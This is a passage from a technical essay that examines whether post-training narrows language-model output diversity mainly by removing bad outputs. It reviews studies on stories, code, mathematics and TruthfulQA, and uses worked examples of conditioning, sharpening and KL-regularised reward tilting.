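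### Stories, where a model is the judge

A story has no test inputs, so Shypula and colleagues had a language model judge both quality and similarity. They applied the measure to 100 story prompts. In further tests with ten prompts each for stories, argumentative essays and brainstorming, GPT-4.1-mini was the judge. It gave each story up to ten points for each of six qualities, including readability, relevance, plot and originality, and scored pairs of stories for overlap in ideas and themes. The researchers then combined the scores in two ways. The "soft" version multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

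$$d(g_j, g_k) = \text{diversity}(g_j, g_k) \times \text{quality}(g_j) \times \text{quality}(g_k)$$

The "hard" version counts a pair as 1 if its diversity and quality are above 0.5, and as 0 otherwise. (The printed formula checks the quality of only one story in each pair. If the researchers really computed it that way, it would have helped the models with more bad stories, which were mostly the base models.)

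On the ten story prompts, base models were far more diverse when the judge ignored quality ($d$ = −3.21). With quality included, post-trained models scored higher, with a $d$ of 0.80 on the soft version and 1.67 on the hard one. Their stories also varied more in wording than the base models' stories, the opposite of the result for programs.

The soft version counts quality twice, which can decide which model scores higher. With the bare prompt, the base Llama 3.1 8B averaged 32.2 out of 100 for story quality and 69.7 for diversity. Tülu 3 8B, its descendant trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 90.7 and 24.8. Multiplying diversity by quality once gives nearly equal scores, 22.4 for the base model and 22.5 for Tülu. Multiplying by quality twice gives 7.2 and 20.4. The paper's own scores for effective diversity are 9.9 and 19.0, so the ranking depends heavily on the second multiplication.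 Counting quality twice is sensible because two stories are a usable pair only if both are good. But a reader who only wants to count the good, different stories in a batch has no reason to penalise failures so heavily.

Individual models' scores also vary more than the overall comparison suggests. The table shows each model's effective diversity for stories, averaged over the three prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

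| Starting model | Base | Tülu, SFT | Tülu, DPO | Tülu, reinforcement learning | Meta's post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 | n/a | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | n/a | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 19.4 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 7.5 |

Every Tülu model scored above its base model, but all four of Meta's own assistants scored below theirs. The prompts may be part of the reason. When Shypula and colleagues added worked examples, the quality score of Meta's post-trained Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 69.4 to 36.3, which suggests the examples disrupted its output. With the bare prompt, it wrote better stories than its base model (69.4 against 56.1) but still had lower effective diversity (11.3 against 18.0). In that case, the gain in quality did not make up for the loss of variety, even on a measure that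 counts quality twice.

Preference tuning also added nothing to supervised fine-tuning here. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the Tülu versions with only supervised fine-tuning did as well as those that went on to reinforcement learning, or slightly better. Their stories were worse on average but more varied, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

All of these scores depend on the judge. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, a language model's choice of the more diverse of two sets of sentences matched people's choice 80.6% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a large difference between models but not a small one, and stories are probably harder to compare than single sentences.

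### Moving the threshold

Any such measure needs a standard for "acceptable", and the choice of standard can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a judge scores each output in the 32-output example from 0 to 10, and the original figures of 8 and 12 came from accepting outputs that scored at least 6. The other rows of this table are also invented.

| Minimum score | Base model: distinct acceptable outputs | Post-trained model: distinct acceptable outputs |
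|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 (0.63) | 13 (0.41) |
| 6 | 8 (0.25) | 12 (0.38) |
| 8 | 3 (0.09) | 10 (0.31) |
| 10 | 1 (0.03) | 0 (0.00) |

Every row uses the same outputs and changes only the quality bar. With a low bar, the base model scores higher because many of its odd, clumsy outputs pass. With a middling or fairly high bar, the post-trained model scores clearly higher. With the highest bar, the base model leads again because it produced one outstanding output and the post-trained model produced none.

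Someone collecting rough ideas to rework might reasonably set the bar at 3, and someone who will publish the text unedited might set it at 8. Results at only one threshold would be useful to only one of them. In the real experiments, preference-tuned models were slightly ahead of fine-tuned ones on the brainstorming prompts with soft scoring (a $d$ of 0.15) but level or just behind with the hard cutoff (−0.02). Neither difference is statistically reliable, so the result is best read as a tie in which the scoring rule can change which group comes out slightly ahead.

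The judge's criteria, as well as the cutoff, determine which outputs count as acceptable. GPT-4.1-mini gives each story six marks, for a total of up to 60, and the hard cutoff requires more than 30. A story with 1 for originality and 6 for everything else passes with 31, while a story with 10 for originality and 4 for everything else fails with 30. One of the other five marks is for a plot with a hook, a crisis, rising and falling action and a resolution, so a good story without a conventional plot is at a disadvantage, and if it misses the cutoff, the measure treats it the same as gibberish.

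## How much of the lost diversity was bad output

Premise 3 is a claim about what share of the variety lost in post-training was bad. A score for effective diversity doesn't measure that share, because it only compares how much usable variety each model offers. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure it. Lake and colleagues searched a base model's answers for helpful content that its post-trained version left out, and found little. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost among correct answers alone, and found a substantial loss on most of their tasks.

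### Searching for helpful answers that went missing

Lake and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether Pluto is a planet or whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Each can be answered "yes" or "no", though a good response usually adds more. The second has 50 questions from web forums, such as who the greatest woman in history is. The researchers picked these by hand because they have several valid answers, and excluded coding, rewriting and summarising tasks.

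They compared five answers from Llama 2 7B with one from its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 rated each base answer from 1 to 5 on how helpful it was and on how fully the chat answer covered it. They also measured coverage by overlap in wording.

On the forum questions, the answers that the chat answer covered least tended to be the least helpful, while the helpful ones mostly overlapped with it. Lake and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model loses little high-quality information. They plot this pattern but don't count the helpful answers that went missing, and that count is the evidence most needed to assess premise 3.

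The overlap in wording is weak evidence because it depends on length. It is the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either, so a short answer can't score well against a long one even if the long one repeats all of it. The base answer "Pluto is NOT a planet." scores 0.02 against a chat answer that makes the same point at length. Base answers to the forum questions averaged 149 words and chat answers 552, and on the disputed questions the averages were 37 and 412. Short answers probably also get low marks for helpfulness, so low overlap and low helpfulness would occur together even if nothing useful had disappeared. GPT-4's rating of coverage doesn't have this problem.

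The helpfulness rating applies to the whole answer, not just the part the reference left out, so the test can detect the loss of good answers but not the loss of good ideas inside poor ones. Suppose a rambling answer about time management contains one clever idea that the chat model's ten tips don't include. GPT-4 would probably rate the answer as unhelpful, and the clever idea would then count as part of a bad output.

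The researchers' sampling would also miss most rare answers. They used a temperature of 0.5, which cuts a token's probability from 0.1 to about 0.012 when the only alternative has a probability of 0.9. They also drew five samples per question, so an idea that appears in 5% of the base model's answers would have only a 23% chance of appearing at least once.

### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

The other half of Lake and colleagues' explanation is aggregation, meaning that a single chat answer contains what the base model spreads over several answers. They describe this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where different answers express different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where one answer covers a range of views.

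Most of the base model's answers to the disputed questions amounted to "yes" or "no", and relatively few gave both sides. Llama 2 Chat gave both sides far more often, and its five answers to a question more often took the same stance. Someone who reads only one answer may well learn more from the chat model.

But "both" isn't always the better answer. When asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, Llama 2 Chat wrote that it always will, and two paragraphs later that it does not necessarily. The stance test would presumably still count this contradiction as "both", since GPT-4 was instructed to ignore whether an answer was factually right.

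Aggregation is also possible only for some requests. A single answer can list eight ways to manage your time, but it can't combine eight short stories into one. The defence therefore works for advice, information and argument, which are the only kinds of request in the study.

### What prompting recovers

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could produce the chat model's answers without further training. They gave it worked examples, sampled five answers from it, and measured the overlap in wording between a chat answer and the closest of the five. For comparison, two chat answers to the same question overlapped by 0.36 on average for the disputed questions and 0.34 for the forum ones.

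On the disputed questions, the base model's closest answer scored 0.11 with no examples, 0.24 with Lin and colleagues' three examples, and 0.27 with examples in which Llama 2 Chat had answered similar questions. Adding a short summary of the chat model's answer to the prompt raised this to 0.31. On the forum questions, the summary brought the score to 0.33, almost the same as the score for two chat answers. The researchers conclude that post-training captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour but doesn't extend it.

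The closest match is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt gave the base model a summary of the answer it had to reproduce. The comparison also uses the best of five base answers but an average pair of chat answers. With the summary, the base model averages 0.25 across all five answers on the disputed questions, well below 0.36.

More importantly, this experiment tests whether the base model can write what the assistant writes. Premise 3 is about the reverse, whether the assistant still writes the good things that the base model wrote. Only the coverage test addresses that, and its results come from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models released in 2023, with GPT-4 making most of the judgments. Lake and colleagues accept that larger models may behave differently, and they warn against taking their results as evidence that post-trained models treat diverse viewpoints properly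 in high-stakes settings.

### Splitting the loss by correctness

An answer key removes the need for a judge. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 7B through its training stages on 15 tasks and drew 16 outputs per prompt. For the Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. With $e_i$ as the vector for output $i$, their score for the diversity of meaning among $K$ outputs is

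$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The score is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and rises as they spread out. $D_a$ is the score for all 16 outputs, and $D_c$ is the score for the correct ones alone, which requires at least two of them. The share of the loss that is residual narrowing is then

$$R = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{post}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{post}}}$$

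Suppose diversity among all outputs, $D_a$, falls from 0.30 to 0.10 during post-training, while diversity among correct outputs, $D_c$, falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The losses are 0.20 and 0.12, so 60% of the total loss is residual narrowing and 40% is quality control.

The table gives the shares reported in the paper's text. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to the scores in the paper's appendix for the finished Think and Instruct models (only Instruct for HumanEval).

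| Task | What counts as correct | Residual share in the text | Residual share from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (requests with format rules) | The output obeys the rules | 83.4% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets of problems) | The final answer is right | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | The program passes its tests | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | The program passes its tests | under 10% | about 10% |

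The two columns roughly agree except on MBPP, where the figures are 38 and 62. Because these add up to 100, the text may have swapped the two parts of the loss. If so, HumanEval is the only one of these tasks where bad output accounts for most of the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both camps are right, to degrees that depend on the task.

### What counts as correct

The highest share comes from IFEval, which has the loosest standard. It checks only whether an output follows instructions about format, so a muddled answer that follows them counts as correct. Keeping only the correct outputs lowers the base model's diversity only from 0.349 to 0.333. Some of the narrowing counted as residual on IFEval may therefore be the removal of plainly bad text. The same could happen in mathematics if a base model reaches the right answer and then moves on to another topic.

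HumanEval has the opposite problem, because the base model rarely succeeds. One of the paper's tables lists its accuracy as 1.6% and another as 18%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. According to the first table, it solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts. Its $D_c$ can only come from problems it solved at least twice, which are presumably the easy ones, where correct programs have little room to differ. The post-trained models' $D_c$ covers nearly the whole set. This mismatch could partly explain the low residual share on HumanEval.

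Vectors made for ordinary prose may also miss differences between programs, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs as well. They broke each program into fragments of its syntax and measured how few fragments two programs share, with a score of 1 meaning that they share none.

| Correct programs | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
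| MBPP | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The paper's text compares Think's score of 0.53 on HumanEval with a score of 0.89 for base and RL-Zero models on MBPP. This overstates the contrast because the two sets contain different problems. When the models are compared on the same problems, correct programs became much more alike in structure on MBPP, but only slightly or not at all on HumanEval. That result fits the higher residual share for MBPP better than it fits the 38% in the text.

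In mathematics, Karouzos and colleagues describe the narrowing among correct outputs as "modest", which seems odd next to a share of 57–64%, but there may have been little variety to lose. They also report the *Vendi score*, an effective number of different outputs that runs from 1, when all 16 are the same, to 16, when none are alike. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the Vendi score for correct outputs was 1.7 for the base model and 1.3 for Think. That drop is small, but it is most of the base model's variety above the minimum of 1. $D_c$ fell by 63% on the same problems.

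### The same accuracy with less variety

One of the study's side experiments is hard to reconcile with premise 3. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think model answer without writing out its reasoning by inserting an empty block where the reasoning would go. Its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell to about the base model's level, but its diversity did not recover.

| | Accuracy | Diversity, all outputs | Diversity, correct outputs |
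|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, base | 48% | 0.146 | 0.119 |
| Algebra, Think without reasoning | 49% | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| Geometry, base | 23% | 0.198 | 0.145 |
| Geometry, Think without reasoning | 20% | 0.089 | 0.064 |

The Think model again makes about as many mistakes as the base model, but it has less than half the variety in both sets, and the gap is just as wide among correct outputs. If the base model were more varied mainly because it made more mistakes, the two models should be about equally varied.

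The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody trained the Think model to answer this way, so its behaviour may be unusual. The two models may also fail differently, with the base model going off topic and the Think model making slips in otherwise conventional solutions. This difference could explain the gap among all outputs, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the gap among correct ones.

### When it helps for wrong answers to differ

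*Majority voting*, a common way to use several attempts at a problem, keeps the answer that occurs most often. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, while the Think model gained only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues interpret the Think model's smaller gain as a drawback of narrower outputs.

The Think model had little left to gain, though, because it was already right 93% of the time and no model in the study found the right answer to more than 97% of these problems in 16 attempts. A single answer from the Think model is also right far more often than the base model's vote, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants the answer.

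Comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On the algebra problems, the Think model without reasoning and an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics were both right about 49% of the time. The vote added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct outputs were twice as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues say that the diversity of correct answers determines how much a model gains from the vote.

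But correct outputs all count toward the same answer, however much their working differs, so a majority vote depends directly on how varied the wrong answers are. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts are right. The right answer wins if the other 60% are split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% each, but loses if they all give the same wrong answer. The RL-Zero model probably gained more because its mistakes were more varied, and models with varied correct outputs may tend to make varied mistakes as well.

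That is a problem for the quality-control argument, which treats variety among bad outputs as worthless. The variety doesn't help someone who reads one answer, but when someone samples sixteen answers and takes the most common one, scattered mistakes are far better than repeated ones because they are less likely to outnumber the correct answer.

### Where in training the variety went

Karouzos and colleagues also measured the loss stage by stage. The table gives the change in diversity of meaning, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over all 15 tasks.

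| | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row doesn't show that the model regained some diversity during fine-tuning. Its developers started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, and Think had already lost 62% of its diversity. Further fine-tuning restored about two-fifths of that loss. Think was trained on answers from two other models, while the examples for Instruct came from several sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the wider range of sources helped, though retraining on new data may by itself make a model's output more varied.

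Summaries of Reddit posts directly test whether losing more variety means losing more bad output. GPT-4.1-mini compared each model's summaries with reference summaries.

| | Diversity | Wins against the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353 | 26.0% |
| Think, fine-tuned | 0.168 | 32.0% |
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.268 | 72.2% |
| Instruct, after preference optimisation | 0.202 | 70.4% |

The fine-tuned Instruct model wrote much better and more varied summaries than its Think counterpart. Preference optimisation then removed about a quarter of that variety without improving the summaries. But on a set of news articles, the same stage cut Instruct's diversity from 0.282 to 0.083 while raising its win rate from 52.0% to 94.4%. The same training stage can therefore reduce diversity with a large gain in quality on one task and no gain on another.

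The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but most also kept its faults. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 49.8% to 61.0%, compared with 56.0% for the base model.

### Stories and other requests without an answer key

The split into $D_a$ and $D_c$ works only where software can check an answer, which it can't do for many of the requests that critics care about. The Think model lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. Some of that loss may be aggregation, but Karouzos and colleagues ran no coverage test that could detect it. Results from their contradiction classifier suggest that Think's answers still disagreed with each other somewhat, but the researchers can't tell whether the answers took different stances or were incoherent.

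For stories, Karouzos and colleagues used prompts from WritingPrompts, a collection of ideas for fiction. The base model's 16 stories per prompt had a Vendi score of 6.9, and both finished models scored 2.6, a drop of about 63%. GPT-4.1-mini preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept almost all of the variety, and GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories about half the time. They conclude that post-training produced better stories but made the variation among them formulaic.

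A 97% win rate means that the base model's stories were nearly always worse, but it doesn't measure how many were bad. On a 0-to-1 measure of distinct word sequences, the base model scored 0.23 and Think scored 0.80, although the base model's stories differed much more in meaning. Stories that each got stuck repeating different phrases would produce scores like these. The sampling temperature of 0.6 may have contributed, since low temperatures encourage repetition, and the base model's score rose to 0.36 at the developers' recommended settings. So some of the 6.9 effective stories were probably junk, but nobody has counted how many.

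The Instruct model's later training stages are more informative, because by then it had stopped writing like a base model. After fine-tuning, its stories already beat the base model's 93.1% of the time. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning raised this win rate to 97.3% and cut the remaining diversity by 27%. That looks like a poor trade-off, although a win rate so close to 100% leaves little room to measure further improvement.

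### Ten answers to a trick question

*The Alignment Tax* makes the boldest claim for the value of a base model's variety. It compares the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It groups each model's ten answers to a question into clusters, which it treats as different meanings. The base model's answers formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the post-trained model's formed 3.58. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained one.

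The method sorts answers by spelling, putting two in the same cluster if they share at least 40% of their distinct pairs of adjacent characters. "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is not a planet" share 15 of 19 pairs (79%), so these opposite answers would be in the same cluster. "No, it was reclassified in 2006" and "Astronomers call it a dwarf planet" share about 15% and would count as different, although they support the same conclusion. Ten strings of gibberish could get the maximum score of 10. A score of 9.26 therefore shows that the base model rarely repeated itself, but not that its answers were meaningful.

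The size of the effect also depends on the model. In the same test, 5.5% of questions had a single cluster for the post-trained Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B. Even for Qwen, the paper gives conflicting figures for answers of up to 200 tokens, 8% from a test on 50 questions and 33.5% from a test on 200 questions.

Clusters also don't show whether answers are true. Karouzos and colleagues measured this for Olmo 3 on TruthfulQA. By their scoring, only 10.0% of the base model's first answers were correct, so most of its variety was among wrong answers. The finished Think and Instruct models did no better, at 8.6% and 8.1%. With 16 attempts per question, however, the base model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5% of the questions, compared with only about 19% for the finished models. Post-training made the answers to these questions far more alike but no more accurate, and it removed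 some correct ones.

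## Removing bad outputs or sharpening the whole distribution

Suppression would remove bad outputs without changing the relative probabilities of the good ones. Sharpening, which makes probable outputs more probable whatever their quality, can also remove a lot of bad text, but it changes those relative probabilities. Defenders of narrowing could call Olmo 3's loss of correct answers unavoidable if every method of removing bad outputs also disturbed the good ones, but suppression would not.

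### Three operations on one distribution

Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model has four acceptable outputs for a prompt. A has a probability of 0.30, B of 0.10, C of 0.05 and D of 0.02. D is the best of the four but the least likely. The other 53 outputs are bad and have a probability of 0.01 each.

*Conditioning* on acceptability gives every bad output a probability of zero and scales up the others by the same factor. If $a(y)$ is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a bad one,

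$$p_{\text{cond}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_z p(z)\,a(z)}$$

This is suppression in its purest form. A was three times as likely as B, and it still is.

*Raising to a power* is pure sharpening, and its formula has no term for quality:

$$p_{\text{power}}(y) = \frac{p(y)^k}{\sum_z p(z)^k}, \qquad k > 1$$

*Reward tilting* multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the output's reward $r(y)$. The smaller the positive number $\beta$, the stronger the effect:

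$$p_{\text{tilt}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\sum_z p(z)\exp(r(z)/\beta)}$$

The table applies all three to the example. Squaring means $k = 2$. Tilting uses $\beta = 0.2$, with a reward of 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for bad ones. In the last row, A's reward is 1.2.

| | A | B | C | D | All bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Conditioning | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
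| Squaring | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Tilting, equal rewards | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Tilting, A's reward 0.2 higher | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Conditioning and squaring reduce overall entropy by similar amounts, from 4.70 bits to 1.43 and 1.19 respectively. Among the acceptable outputs alone, however, conditioning leaves entropy at 1.43 bits, while squaring reduces it to 0.66.

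Squaring removes most of the bad text in this example only because each bad output is rarer than A. If A had been bad, squaring would still have raised it to 83%. Squaring also makes the best output, D, harder to find. On average, D appears once in 50 draws from the base model, once in about 24 after conditioning, and once in 270 after squaring.

With the higher reward for A, tilting leaves B, C and D about as likely as they were in the base model, and A gains nearly all the probability that the bad outputs lose. Finding D therefore takes no more samples than before, but the good outputs are much less varied because more of them are A.

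Squaring the probabilities of whole responses differs from halving the temperature, which acts on one token at a time. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) stress this difference in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "No" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of "Yes" answers to 69%, while squaring raises the share of "No" to 82%, because each full "Yes" answer had a probability of only 6%.

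Mittal and colleagues also tested how far sharpening alone can improve a model. They trained a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B towards the responses most probable under its starting version, which is the limit of raising $p$ to ever higher powers. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at 63.5%, then fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Training on correctness reached 66.9% and stayed there. The most probable responses tended to be short, and when the researchers removed the advantage of stopping early, the sharpened model finished at 60.0%. So sharpening can raise quality only as long as probable responses are also good.

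### Why reinforcement learning tilts the distribution

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus a charge for moving away from the starting distribution $p$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{tilt}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

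where $Z$ is the sum that divides $p_{\text{tilt}}$. The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum before it is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $p_{\text{tilt}}$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible $\pi$ is therefore the tilted distribution.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to compare any two outputs:

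$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two outputs have the same reward, the last term is zero and the outputs keep their old ratio, whatever the value of $\beta$. So when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the optimum is very close to the original distribution conditioned on a right answer. But any difference in reward changes the ratio exponentially. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio between two outputs' probabilities by more than $10^{43}$.

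*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless proves that the KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof defines "collapse" as some output's probability falling to exactly zero, which the exponential formula does rule out. But nobody will ever draw an output that is $10^{43}$ times rarer than another, so the guarantee does little to ensure variety in practice.

Unlike squaring, tilting can lift a rare output above a common one. In the example, D becomes as likely as A when its reward is higher by $0.2 \times \ln(0.30/0.02)$, or about 0.54. If its reward is only 0.2 higher, D becomes more likely than A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.074. This works only if D's better quality earns it a higher reward. If the reward instead rises with $\log p(y)$, as it would under typicality bias, tilting is equivalent to raising $p$ to a power.

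### How equal rewards can still end in one answer

By this theory, training with right-or-wrong rewards should suppress errors and leave the ratios among correct outputs unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a simple task. Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the plain training runs collapsed to a single number.

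Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was the more likely number at the start. The rest presumably settled on 2. The formula doesn't allow for that, because equal rewards can never move a less common output ahead of a more common one. So the optimum can't fully explain the narrowing, and some of it must happen before training reaches the optimum.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe one such cause in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. Training can reward a correct output only if the model produces it, so correct outputs that were already probable are more likely to be rewarded. They call this *selection bias*. In eight draws from the example distribution, A has a 94% chance of appearing at least once, while D has a 15% chance.

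Suppose a batch contains A and B but neither C nor D. If the software assigns a reward of 0 to every output outside the batch, as in Gai and colleagues' model, the tilted distribution gives A 0.74, B 0.25 and D 0.0003. Training has then treated D, the best output, as a bad one. Fresh draws during training could correct the mistake, though D is now about 60 times less likely to be drawn than before. Real models also generalise, so rewarding A may make D more likely if the two are similar.

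They also describe a *reinforcement bias*, in which a correct output gains probability in proportion to the probability it started with. This is true but less damaging than it sounds, because conditioning does the same. It multiplies the probabilities of A and D by the same factor of about 2.1, so A gains 0.34 and D only 0.02, but A remains 15 times as likely as D. Reinforcement bias therefore preserves the base model's ratios between correct outputs, whereas selection bias changes them.

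Ratios can shift even when training has perfect knowledge of the rewards. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, each small update changes the score $u_i$ of output $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's current average reward. A and D earn the same reward, but A's score rises faster because A is more probable, and the difference grows with each update. If each output in the example had its own score and the updates were tiny and exact, A would hold 93% by the time the bad outputs were down to 5%, and D would have 0.2%. That is sharper than squaring. A neural network doesn't keep a separate score for each response, so the calculation illustrates a tendency and doesn't predict a result. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original ratios, but some developers set it to zero.

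Researchers disagree about which part of this process to blame. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) consider the target sound and blame how training approaches it. Reinforcement learning minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, which heavily penalises outputs that the target rules out but only lightly penalises missing some that it allows. The *forward* divergence does the opposite. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target instead. They argue that the contrast between the divergences matters mainly for models too simple to match the target, and that a flexible enough model would reach it with either one.

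Part of the dispute comes from different standards of diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward output to be about equally probable. Conditioning fails that standard, since it leaves A with a probability of 0.64 and D with 0.04. Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the base model's ratios, which conditioning does exactly. Premise 3, that post-training removes mainly bad outputs, requires only this weaker standard, because a model can remove bad outputs without correcting the base model's preference for A.

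### Preference votes and example answers

Direct preference optimisation has the same tilted optimum as reinforcement learning but takes its rewards from votes. If raters prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $w$, the ideal result is

$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An even vote leaves the ratio unchanged. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a vote of 55 to 45 multiplies it by about 7.4. If A wins by that margin against each of B, C and D, its share of the acceptable outputs rises from 64% to 93%. Bad outputs that lose by 95 to 5 almost disappear. The training removes bad text, as expected under the quality-control view, but it also makes nearly all the acceptable outputs A, even though voters only slightly preferred A to the others.

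The effect can be even stronger when each pair of responses has only one vote. The winner then appears to win every time, so $w$ is 1 and the formula has no finite answer. Training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as the end of the run. The method's loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so halving the probability of both leaves the loss unchanged. The freed probability can go to outputs that no rater has seen.

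*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) treats this concentration as useful. It notes that methods which concentrate on one part of the target distribution often perform better than methods which try to cover all of it, and proposes a change that makes training concentrate more.

Unlike all three operations, supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the distribution of the example answers, whatever the base model's ratios were. Lambert describes it as minimising the forward KL divergence, which favours covering everything in the data. But a model that covers a narrow set of examples will still be narrow. This matters for Olmo 3's Think model, which lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning could introduce its biases.

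### Rewarding rare good outputs

If training favours correct outputs that were already common, developers can compensate by rewarding rare correct outputs more. A popular method is to add an *entropy bonus*. Gai and colleagues' version subtracts a multiple of $\log p(y)$ from every output's reward. This logarithm is more negative for rarer outputs, so they get a larger bonus even when they are bad.

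Gai and colleagues' remedy, *differential smoothing*, gives the bonus only to correct outputs. In the worked example, with equal rewards and a bonus of $-0.1\log p(y)$, the general and selective bonuses both flatten the distribution over good outputs, reducing A to about 0.44 and raising D to about 0.11. But the general bonus leaves 2.8% of the probability on bad outputs, compared with 0.3% for the selective one.

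In their experiments, the general bonus helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, and hurt on a set of mathematics problems with few solutions. A penalty on entropy did the reverse. They report that differential smoothing improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. They also state a theorem that it beats the general bonus on correctness and diversity. The printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way, probably by mistake, since they define diversity so that a lower score means more of it.

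GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called MARA. Among outputs that meet a quality threshold, it raises the rewards of the rare ones until all have the same target probability. It would give A, B, C and D about 0.25 each. In many MARA runs on the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to produce the two numbers nearly equally often.

MARA was also applied to Qwen3-1.7B, an already post-trained model, on more ordinary chat requests. Out of ten responses, an average of 4.0 were distinct at the start, 3.9–4.0 after two standard methods, and 4.1 or 4.6 after the two versions of MARA. The margins of error were about 0.25, so only the 4.6 looks like a real gain. The average distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.220 at the start to about 0.19 after the standard methods, and didn't recover with MARA, at 0.186 or 0.193.

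Other proposals change different parts of the formula. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a KL penalty counteracts the pressure to collapse without removing it. It divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so a successful outcome gets a smaller reward as it becomes more likely. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the KL penalty's reference distribution and reports better results on mathematics for both single and repeated attempts.

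All these methods can make good outputs more varied than the base model's, which goes beyond quality control. They also need a reliable way to judge which outputs are good. If a judge rates a rare but worthless story as good, a bonus for rarity makes that story more likely.

### Learning only from mistakes

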